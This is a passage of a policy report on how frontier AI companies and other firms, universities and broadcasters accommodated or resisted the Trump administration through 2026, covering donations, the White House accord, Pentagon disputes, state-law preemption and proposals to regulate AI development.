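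The accord stated that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Both could support the accord because it did not commit the government to anything.

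The companies also accepted some of the president's language. Trump signed an order that day replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The companies' agreement is officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

OpenAI's president had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, and Anthropic had given Trump nothing. Both companies attended the lunch, and Trump refused both. Neither money nor access changed Trump's mind on this question. He objected to general rules but not to every restriction, since his officials had been willing in June to take one company's models off the market and delay another's. Access may have helped get the audit promises and the sentence about future laws into the accord, but Trump could grant those while giving up almost nothing.

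### Preparing for a changed Congress

Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were also bracing for Democratic control of Congress after the midterm elections. By late October, officials and lawmakers saw AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

The elections of 3 November shifted power away from Trump's party. Voters also sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted that day. Trump had predicted at the lunch that data centres would become "very popular".

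The companies had done much of their preparation earlier. Anthropic had built ties to both parties through its employee-funded political committee and by hiring a former Obama aide, and the super PAC that Brockman helped fund was also bipartisan. These steps would have been useful whichever party won, which suggests that the companies never expected good relations with Trump to be enough.

Amodei's request also changed after the election. In September he had asked companies and governments to coordinate, with few details about legislation, but in November he outlined a law. He may have been preparing for the new Congress, which would meet in January 2027, but the September accord's failure to produce binding rules also gave him a reason. Access to the president would still be necessary with a friendlier Congress, because Trump could veto a bill and an override would require two-thirds of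 both chambers.

### The appeals of 30 November

Three of the largest labs spoke out again within hours of one another on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argued that only a legal requirement would make every company comply.

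Altman and Brockman instead wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far AI could surpass people, and to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared safety standards. An agreement among companies was closer than Amodei's law to what Trump had endorsed in September, although OpenAI's limits would go well beyond the accord. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

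Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Sacks answered that Amodei's plan was obviously regulatory capture, repeating an accusation he had made in October 2025. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a lab sells a single family of models. He argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were adopting.

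In a 2 December column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, though members of Congress had drafted several bills. The labs continued the discussion among themselves. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's results on the measure OpenAI had suggested for setting limits, how well a model predicts text. He offered to collaborate but warned that the measure was easy to game.

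### Whether the proposed rules would serve the largest companies

Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might simply want rules that would block new competitors. Sacks makes a more specific version of this argument. If an audit and a risk assessment cost $2 million per model, a lab with one model family could easily pay, but a manufacturer with 30 small models for different factories would owe $60 million and would probably give most of them up.

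How strong this objection is depends on which models a law covers. Amodei describes his proposal as frontier legislation, and a threshold like the one in California's law would exempt a manufacturer's small models. That would answer Sacks's objection but leave another danger unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

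Limits on speed could also protect the leaders, because if every company slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies' positions fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models and supported pacing, while Meta was trying to catch up and Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires. Musk is an exception, because he backed pacing even though xAI was behind the leaders.

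Amodei replied briefly to the charge of capture, writing that Anthropic had long supported well-considered regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. This suggests he has been consistent, but it doesn't address who would gain from the rules. His stronger evidence is that the proposed powers would also apply to Anthropic and could stop it from releasing a product it had spent billions on.

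### Calling for restraint while racing

Other critics accepted the warnings but objected to Anthropic's conduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also criticized Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish.

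On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

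Amodei's second essay contains an answer to this criticism. He admitted "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He argued that a leading company has more influence over how its rivals behave, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thought stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

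Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei had asserted, without really arguing, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

Both companies had also slowed some of their own work. Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed the start of training its next one by six weeks. OpenAI halted the release of a model the day before the White House lunch, and Altman said the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

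The companies gave something up by delaying, so the delays are better evidence of their sincerity than the essays. But each company chose the length of its own delay and could end it whenever a rival moved ahead. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, who may eventually be able to tell outsiders whether it is slowing down as much as it claims.

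## Accommodation by law firms, universities, media companies and manufacturers

In 2025 Trump also pressured law firms, universities, broadcasters and manufacturers. Some law firms and universities settled, while others fought very similar threats in court. That makes it easier to compare settling with going to court than it is among the frontier AI companies, where only Anthropic went to court.

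### The orders against law firms

Between February and April 2025, Trump signed orders and memoranda punishing law firms whose lawyers had investigated him or worked for his opponents. The orders sought to suspend the lawyers' security clearances and keep them out of federal buildings. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired a targeted firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure rule threatened firms' income most directly, because it would give companies with federal contracts a reason to hire other lawyers.

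Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, sued over Trump's order against it in March, and Judge Beryl Howell blocked part of the order on the 12th. Eight days later Paul Weiss settled. It promised $40 million of free legal work and an end to its diversity policies, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that winning in court would not have been enough, because clients would still have seen the firm as "persona non grata with the Administration".

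Eight more firms settled by 11 April, before Trump had signed any order against them. They were Skadden, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, Milbank, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher and Cadwalader. Each promised $100 million or $125 million of free work, which brought the total to $940 million. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) pointed out that Trump was getting bigger concessions with weaker threats. Four firms that promised $125 million faced only an investigation of their diversity policies.

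Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's executive orders against them, and all four won at trial level in May and June 2025. Judge Beryl Howell wrote that the order against Perkins Coie sent the message that "lawyers must stick to the party line, or else", as quoted in Roll Call's *Trump v law firms president uses power on potential court foes* (2025).

The Justice Department appealed, said on 2 March 2026 that it was dropping the appeals, and reversed that decision the next day. A D.C. Circuit panel of Judge Neomi Rao and two Obama appointees heard the combined case in May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that the department's best chances were to revive the part of the orders about security clearances or to win a dissent from Rao, who four months later joined the decision against Anthropic.

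The department may have reversed its position because the deals depended on the orders. *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing*, a column in Bloomberg Government, argues that Trump could no longer enforce the settlements if the rulings against the orders stood. The settlements may have been unenforceable anyway. Veteran lawyers quoted in OPB's *Trump's deals with law firms* (2025) said the deals did not appear legally valid.

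### What each group of firms gained and lost

The firms that settled said they had given up little. A&O Shearman told Congress that its agreement did not let the administration choose its clients or cases, according to AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*. Trump disagreed and suggested using the firms for trade negotiations. White House officials thought some of the free work could go to defending him or his allies in investigations, according to a news report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Alters His 'Deal' with BigLaw and Wants to Extort Legal Services*.

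Kirkland & Ellis did some of this work by helping the government with trade deals, as a lobbyist confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law's Trump Deals Pose Ongoing Risks, Keker Leaders Warn*. But ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* reports that other firms seemed reluctant to take on conservative causes, and that some took cases against the administration. Because the terms were vague, Trump could demand more and the firms could do less.

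The firms that settled lost some clients. The Wall Street Journal found 11 companies that were moving work away from them or giving more to firms that had not settled. The companies' reason, according to Mediaite's *Major Corporations — Including Oracle, McDonald's, and Morgan Stanley — Are Dumping Law Firms*, was that a firm that gave in so quickly might not fight hard for its clients. Microsoft dropped Latham from its list of preferred firms, according to Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients*. It also moved a case from another settling firm to Jenner & Block, which had refused to settle. A few months later, Microsoft itself accommodated the president by donating to Trump's ballroom.

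Anthropic was more consistent. It stopped using Skadden and Latham after their deals. It hired WilmerHale when it sued the Pentagon in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* (2026) reported.

The largest law firms' losses were small. Latham's revenue rose to $8.3 billion in 2025, and the $125 million it promised was about 1.5 percent of that. Lawyers also left, including at least three associates at Skadden and four prominent partners at Paul Weiss who started their own firm. It is hard to say how unusual these departures were, because nobody has counted departures at comparable firms that Trump left alone.

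The government made further demands on the firms after they settled. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled, and the four that had sued, for the messages of Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, had sued over the attacks on law firms and asked for the same material. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms that settled feared a new executive order if they resisted. Masnick is a harsh critic of the firms, but he also cites the legal commentator David Lat's view that the deals had not turned out badly for them.

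The firms that fought also had losses. Some told the courts they had lost business from anxious clients, and the government suspended the clearances of at least three lawyers at Jenner and WilmerHale. But the firms owed the government no free work, and they gained clients who admired their decision to fight.

The orders probably had their largest effect on firms that Trump never named. Reuters reviewed the websites of the 50 highest-earning US firms and found that by the end of July 2025, 46 had removed or edited material about diversity and 17 had edited descriptions of their free legal work. Its review of court records also found a sharp decline in major firms challenging government policies, and the four victories in court didn't reverse this.

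### Columbia and Harvard

Research universities depend more on federal grants than any law firm does on federal contracts. In March 2025 the administration cancelled $400 million of grants and contracts with Columbia University, accusing it of tolerating antisemitism. Two weeks later Columbia accepted most of the administration's demands, including new rules on protest and outside review of its Middle Eastern studies department. The government did not restore the money, and it froze more of Columbia's research funding that spring.

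Columbia reached a formal settlement in July, after its first round of concessions had brought it almost nothing. It agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle employment claims, to hand over admissions data, and to accept an independent monitor until 2028. The administration restored most of the cancelled grants and let Columbia compete for new ones. Columbia could afford the settlement because it stood to lose more than $1 billion a year in federal funding.

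Harvard refused a broader set of demands in April 2025, including outside audits of the political views of its students and staff. The administration froze $2.2 billion in grants within hours and later tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. Harvard sued, and in September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the university for protected speech. The government then began to release much of the money.

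Harvard's dispute with the government continued after its victory. The government appealed in December 2025, and in February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion from the university, twice the amount he had mentioned for a deal the previous autumn. The Justice Department then filed new suits over Harvard's admissions records and its treatment of Jewish students. Harvard had kept control of its own affairs but still faced legal costs and further attempts to cut its funding, whereas Columbia had paid for a more predictable relationship with the government.

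Harvard could fight partly because its endowment, at more than $50 billion, is the largest of any university. In October 2025 the administration offered nine less wealthy universities preferential funding if they signed a "compact" that would limit foreign enrolment, freeze tuition and require changes to protect conservative ideas. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology declined first, and six others followed within weeks, including Brown and the University of Pennsylvania, which had both settled with the administration that summer. Refusing the compact was less risky because it offered a reward instead of threatening an immediate penalty.

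### ABC and Paramount

In December 2024, Disney's ABC settled a defamation suit that Trump had brought because an anchor said on air that a jury had found him liable for rape, when it had found him liable for sexual abuse. ABC paid $15 million towards his future presidential library and $1 million in legal fees. The anchor's error made the suit stronger than the ones Trump brought against Meta, X and YouTube.

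Within months the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, was investigating Disney's diversity policies. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action over a remark by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. When Kimmel returned, Trump suggested going after ABC again and cited the earlier payment, writing, "Last time I went after them, they gave me $16 Million Dollars."

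Trump sued CBS over how it edited an interview with Kamala Harris, a claim that many lawyers considered weak. CBS's owner, Paramount, also needed the FCC to approve its $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Paramount settled the lawsuit for $16 million at the start of July 2025. The FCC approved the merger about three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, denied any connection between the lawsuit and the merger.

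Paramount's payment looks more like a political exchange than anything known about the AI companies' gifts, because Paramount wanted one identifiable decision from the government and got it soon after paying. This sequence does not prove a bargain, since regulators approve most mergers of this kind. The payment also did not win Trump's lasting approval. In December 2025 he complained that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* had become worse under its new owners.

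### Apple, Nvidia and Intel

Trump's tariffs gave him power over companies that make their products abroad. In May 2025 he threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones made outside the United States. On 6 August Tim Cook raised Apple's investment pledge to $600 billion in the Oval Office and gave Trump a glass disc made by Corning, an American supplier, on a 24-karat gold base. At the same event Trump announced a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips and said companies building in the United States, including Apple, would not pay it.

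Apple's gift to Trump was worth almost nothing compared with the tariff exemption the company received, but Trump had his own reasons to spare Apple. He had already exempted smartphones from his main tariffs in April, and a tax on iPhones would have raised prices for millions of voters. The ceremony may have helped preserve his earlier decision and given him a public success in return.

In April 2025 the administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a weakened chip designed for China. That summer, after Jensen Huang met Trump, officials agreed to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a licence meant to protect national security should not be for sale.

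Nvidia got little from these terms at first, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. The administration later collected this share as a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China, rather than calling it an export tax.

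On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion. Washington had already awarded Intel nearly all of that money under Biden to build factories and make secure chips. Trump dropped his demand, and Tan remained chief executive.

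Intel received the money sooner and with fewer conditions, and its share price rose well above what the government had paid, but the other shareholders had to give up a tenth of the company for grants that had not originally required any shares. No frontier AI company is known to have given the government a stake. The government mainly wanted to use or test their models, and even Anthropic's settlement in June 2026 involved access and computing power but no shares.

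### Tariff exemptions in Trump's first term

Individual cases cannot show whether political support helps companies on average. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, tests this using the tariffs that Trump put on Chinese goods from 2018. Importers could apply to have a product exempted, and officials published their decisions. The paper compares listed companies' political donations and lobbying with the outcomes of their roughly 7,000 applications, about 15 percent of which officials approved.

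Companies that supported Republicans had about a one in five chance of getting a tariff exemption, compared with one in ten for companies that supported Democrats. The researchers called the process "a very effective spoils system". Many of the donations predated the tariffs, so the companies could not have made them to win exemptions. Officials are therefore more likely to have rewarded allies than to have sold individual decisions.

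If each group filed 100 applications, Republican supporters would win about 20 and Democratic supporters about 10, so most applications from both groups would fail. The study is observational, so the groups could differ in ways it did not measure, such as how easily they could find suppliers outside China.

Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends* (2020), found that companies' shares tended to do better than expected around their executives' meetings with senior officials in the Obama administration. After Trump won in 2016, shares in companies with good access to Obama's White House did worse than those of similar companies without it. Investors seem to have valued access but expected it to end when Obama left office.

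Researchers would find it hard to repeat the tariff study for the second term. Trump announced many of the 2025 exemptions by order, and nobody can calculate a success rate for them without a public list of rejected applicants.

### Why a target may settle when refusing together would be better

In April 2025 Rachel Cohen, who had left Skadden over its response to Trump, and the law professor Kevin Cope compared the law firms' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In an invented example, two rival firms face the same threat, and settling costs a firm $100 million in free work. If both refuse, each loses $40 million in legal fees and business from nervous clients. If only one refuses, it loses $300 million as clients leave, and $80 million of that business goes to the firm that settled, reducing its net loss to $20 million.

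| | B settles | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A settles** | A loses $100 million, B loses $100 million | A loses $20 million, B loses $300 million |
| **A refuses** | A loses $300 million, B loses $20 million | A loses $40 million, B loses $40 million |

If B settles, A loses $100 million by settling and $300 million by refusing. If B refuses, A still does better by settling, with a loss of $20 million instead of $40 million. B faces the same choice, so both settle and lose $100 million each, although each would have lost only $40 million if both had refused.

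The result depends on how much business a firm can take from a rival. If being the only firm to settle brought A just $30 million, its net loss would be $70 million, and it would prefer to refuse as long as B did. The firms would then only need to trust each other to refuse. In the original example, a promise to refuse would not be enough, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

The figures also depend on how much a firm loses by refusing alone. Judges blocked most of the orders within weeks, and some clients moved towards the firms that had sued. If a firm that refused alone lost only $60 million and its rival gained no business, settling would cost $100 million whatever the other firm did, and refusing would always cost less. The firms that settled in April had already seen three others win temporary court orders, so they either doubted that those victories would last or, like Karp,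 feared losing clients even if they did.

Many of the firms that settled rely heavily on corporate deals, and their clients often need government approval for mergers. The four that sued do more litigation, where a reputation for fighting is an advantage. The same order could therefore affect two firms quite differently.

### How the AI companies' position differed

The Pentagon's demand to use AI models for "all lawful purposes" is the AI case most like this example. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. The OpenAI and Google employees who asked their leaders to hold to Anthropic's limits were proposing this joint refusal. But xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The way donors to the inauguration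 imitated one another also resembles the example, on a much smaller scale.

A joint refusal is also legally harder for AI companies. More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, and the law protects such appeals to a court. But competitors that agree to sell to a customer only on certain terms may break antitrust law. OpenAI could publicly oppose Anthropic's punishment, as it did, but the companies would have taken a legal risk by agreeing in advance to reject the Pentagon's contract.

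The comparison fits most of the AI companies' other accommodation poorly because it depends on every target preferring to refuse if it could do so safely. AI companies expected to profit from cheap chatbots for agencies and from new data centres, so they had little reason to refuse. Musk had complained about "woke" AI for years before Trump signed an order against it. An industry agreement to resist would not have changed much of this conduct.

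The government also needed the AI companies more than any particular law firm. It could hire other lawyers if Kirkland refused to work on trade deals, but agencies still wanted Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Chen, in *Anthropic plays the long game big*, contrasted Anthropic's refusal with the nine firms' deals and called the refusal both brave and savvy business. Chen may be right, but refusing alone was less dangerous for Anthropic than for most of Trump's other targets because officials could not easily replace its product.

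## Whether accommodation brought influence or cost independence

The table compares the six main frontier companies and their leaders from late 2024 to early December 2026. "Mixed" means a company accommodated the administration in some ways and openly opposed it in others.

| Company | Gave or accepted | Refused or opposed | Received | Penalties and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million from Altman for the inauguration; $25 million from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc.; ChatGPT for $1; "all lawful purposes" | Anthropic's designation, in public statements | Stargate launch at the White House; classified Pentagon work | GPT-5.6 held back for about two weeks |
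| Anthropic (mixed) | Claude for $1; earlier access to models and computing power for government tests | Unlimited military use; a ban on state AI laws | Pentagon agreement in 2025; new civilian sales deal in 2026 | Exclusion from Pentagon work; order to all agencies to drop Claude; two models taken offline |
| Google | $1 million for the inauguration; $22 million of settlement money for the ballroom; Gemini for 47 cents; "any lawful" use, reportedly | No open refusal known | Classified Pentagon work, reportedly; council seat for Sergey Brin | Justice Department sought tougher antitrust penalties |
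| Microsoft (mixed) | $1 million for the inauguration; $10 million for the ballroom | Parts of GSA's AI clause; regulation without clear rules | Modest growth in contracts | Trump's call to fire an executive |
| Meta | $1 million for the inauguration; $25 million settlement; $5 million for the ballroom | No open refusal known | Council seat for Zuckerberg; US help against European fines | Antitrust suit continued |
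| xAI | About $290 million from Musk in the 2024 elections; Grok for 42 cents; all lawful purposes | No open refusal by the company known | Pentagon agreement; federal support in a lawsuit | None known |

All six companies accommodated the administration to some extent, so they can be compared only by how much they did so. Anthropic sold Claude to agencies for a dollar weeks after lobbying against a ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 it gave the government more access to its models while suing the Pentagon. Microsoft's opposition was much milder, and it also donated to the White House ballroom. Only Anthropic openly refused a cabinet secretary's demand, and it suffered the heaviest penalties, but officials also pressured companies that had donated generously.

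### Access to officials

Company leaders themselves make the case that accommodation brought influence. After his gift to MAGA Inc., Brockman praised the administration's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" in a post quoted by Public Citizen. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the relationship in similar terms, saying Trump was using his closeness to "private-sector titans" to secure American technological dominance, according to *Big Tech gets what it wants* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

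Accommodation seems to have brought earlier access to the president. Public Citizen found that Altman met Trump at Mar-a-Lago and at Trump's New Jersey golf club during 2025. Amodei first met the president one-on-one at a dinner in September 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026).

Some executives gained formal access in March 2026, when Trump put Zuckerberg, Brin and Jensen Huang on his council of science and technology advisers. In *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, counts one scientist among the first 13 appointees and notes that academics, doctors and researchers filled earlier councils.

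The clearest example of influence is a series of phone calls in May 2026. Officials had drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing while executives were travelling to it, after calls from David Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice. The version Trump signed 12 days later asked for up to 30 days of access before a company shared a model with trusted partners. The two periods end at different points, so they are not directly comparable, but the callers won a delay and probably a lighter review.

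OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the draft. Two of OpenAI's competitors got the signing postponed despite Brockman's $25 million, so one company's influence could harm another's interests.

Access also lets companies explain their technology to officials. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But Anthropic had given Trump no money, and its engineers still had similar discussions with officials that June because one of its models worried the government.

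### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws is the policy win most often attributed to the companies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes it as the result of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta and Microsoft had also asked the White House to override state laws, according to Public Citizen.

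A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a broadband fund. Trump also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to consider rules or policies that would override state ones. He told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and certain other subjects.

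Sacks defended the order by pointing to more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures and "50 states running in 50 different directions", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Differing rules do raise costs for a company that sells one model nationwide. Many legal experts and consumer groups opposed the order, and in a survey cited by The Star, 57 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Trump's supporters opposed federal overrides of state AI laws.

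The order achieved less than the companies wanted. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 there was no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state, and that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. New York and Illinois joined California in passing laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Illinois went further than California by requiring independent audits.

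Congress did not override state laws either. In June Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December she was sponsoring one of three major frontier AI bills, none of which would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

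xAI got the most concrete help. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump's order had criticized by name. The Justice Department then joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Within days a magistrate judge had suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the pause, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The pause helped every company the law covered, including those that had given Trump nothing.

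The order might also have come without the companies' gifts. The action plan had directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funds before the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., and Sacks had for months wanted to override state laws. Lobbying may have kept the issue alive after the Senate rejected a ban, but the companies were asking for something Trump's advisers already favoured.

### The case that companies lost independence

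Critics often point to the companies' silence on issues they used to speak about. When Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk all criticized him. When he withdrew again in 2025, they said nothing, according to Public Citizen. The group acknowledges that the companies had another motive, since they wanted electricity from any source for their AI data centres. Whatever the motive, Trump faced less criticism from executives whose views once had some influence.

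Companies also changed their commitments when the government changed. In Salon's *Why AI chatbots are getting more political*, Daniel Schiff, a professor of technology policy at Purdue University, compared AI companies' political positions to the diversity programmes that many firms adopted and then dropped after Trump returned. Google and Microsoft cut back such programmes. According to Public Citizen, Zuckerberg told Trump's adviser Stephen Miller about Meta's planned changes before the company announced them. If so, Meta wanted the incoming administration to know about a supposedly internal decision. Employees at OpenAI and Google raised a similar concern about military use when they asked their leaders to keep the limits Anthropic had set.

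The companies' dependence on officials became clearer in the summer of 2026, when Microsoft's donations had not secured the predictable rules it wanted. In an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, the company's president complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that without rules "businesses can't plan". Smith thought the government was right to act on a security risk in Anthropic's Fable 5 but needed better legal tools than export controls, the only one it had. He also worried that foreign customers would stop buying American AI if they could not count on its supply.

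A company that wanted officials' goodwill also had to work out which officials mattered. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, Kahn reported. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. But after the government lifted its restrictions on the model, a White House official denied that it had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission, Axios reported.

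Altman told employees that the process was "not our preferred long-term model", in a memo quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. After the restrictions ended, he called the process "very productive" on television. The two remarks are compatible, and OpenAI had also stated its reservations publicly. The company remained free to object, but it did not release the model while the restrictions were in place, although it was free to do so.

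Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, thought the voluntary reviews were the right step for companies and government in the circumstances, "but we should never have been here". He blamed years of failing to pass technology laws, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. In the same article, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed the government's lack of expertise. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's action plan. Both explanations suggest that the companies would have depended on officials' discretion even if they had given Trump nothing.

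Companies close to one administration may also face trouble under the next. The lobbying firm Holland & Knight warned companies that Democrats might investigate their dealings with the administration, including gifts to the ballroom, according to Tech Policy Press' *Don't Trust Trump, Don't Trust Big Tech* (2026).

Pursuit's *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, published by the University of Melbourne, goes further and compares American technology companies to Chinese ones that must comply when the state makes demands. The comparison overstates how much independence the American companies have lost. Anthropic sued the federal government, won one of its two cases at the first full ruling, and continued to sell to other agencies. Smith criticized federal policy on the record, and there is no sign that officials punished Microsoft for it.

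### How similar companies fared

The Pentagon agreements of summer 2025 are a useful test because four companies received them at about the same time. Donations do not seem to have made a difference at that stage. Public Citizen points out that xAI announced its agreement weeks after Musk gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., but Anthropic, which gave nothing, got an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling.

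By the spring of 2026 the government was treating the companies less equally. Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and both companies were limiting access to selected partners. The White House blocked Anthropic from adding more partners but did not examine OpenAI's expansion as closely, according to Kahn. Because the models' abilities were similar, this is some of the best evidence that accommodation brought gentler treatment. But there are other possible reasons for the difference. Mythos came first, Anthropic had publicized its dangers, and officials worried that the company would run short of computing power for government work.

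OpenAI's advantage did not last. In June officials held back GPT-5.6 despite everything the company and its leaders had given.

Anthropic lost defence work and some customers because of its resistance, but it kept growing. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, about 80 percent more than investors' valuation in May. Investors bought the shares knowing that, since May, the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and an appeals court had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations.

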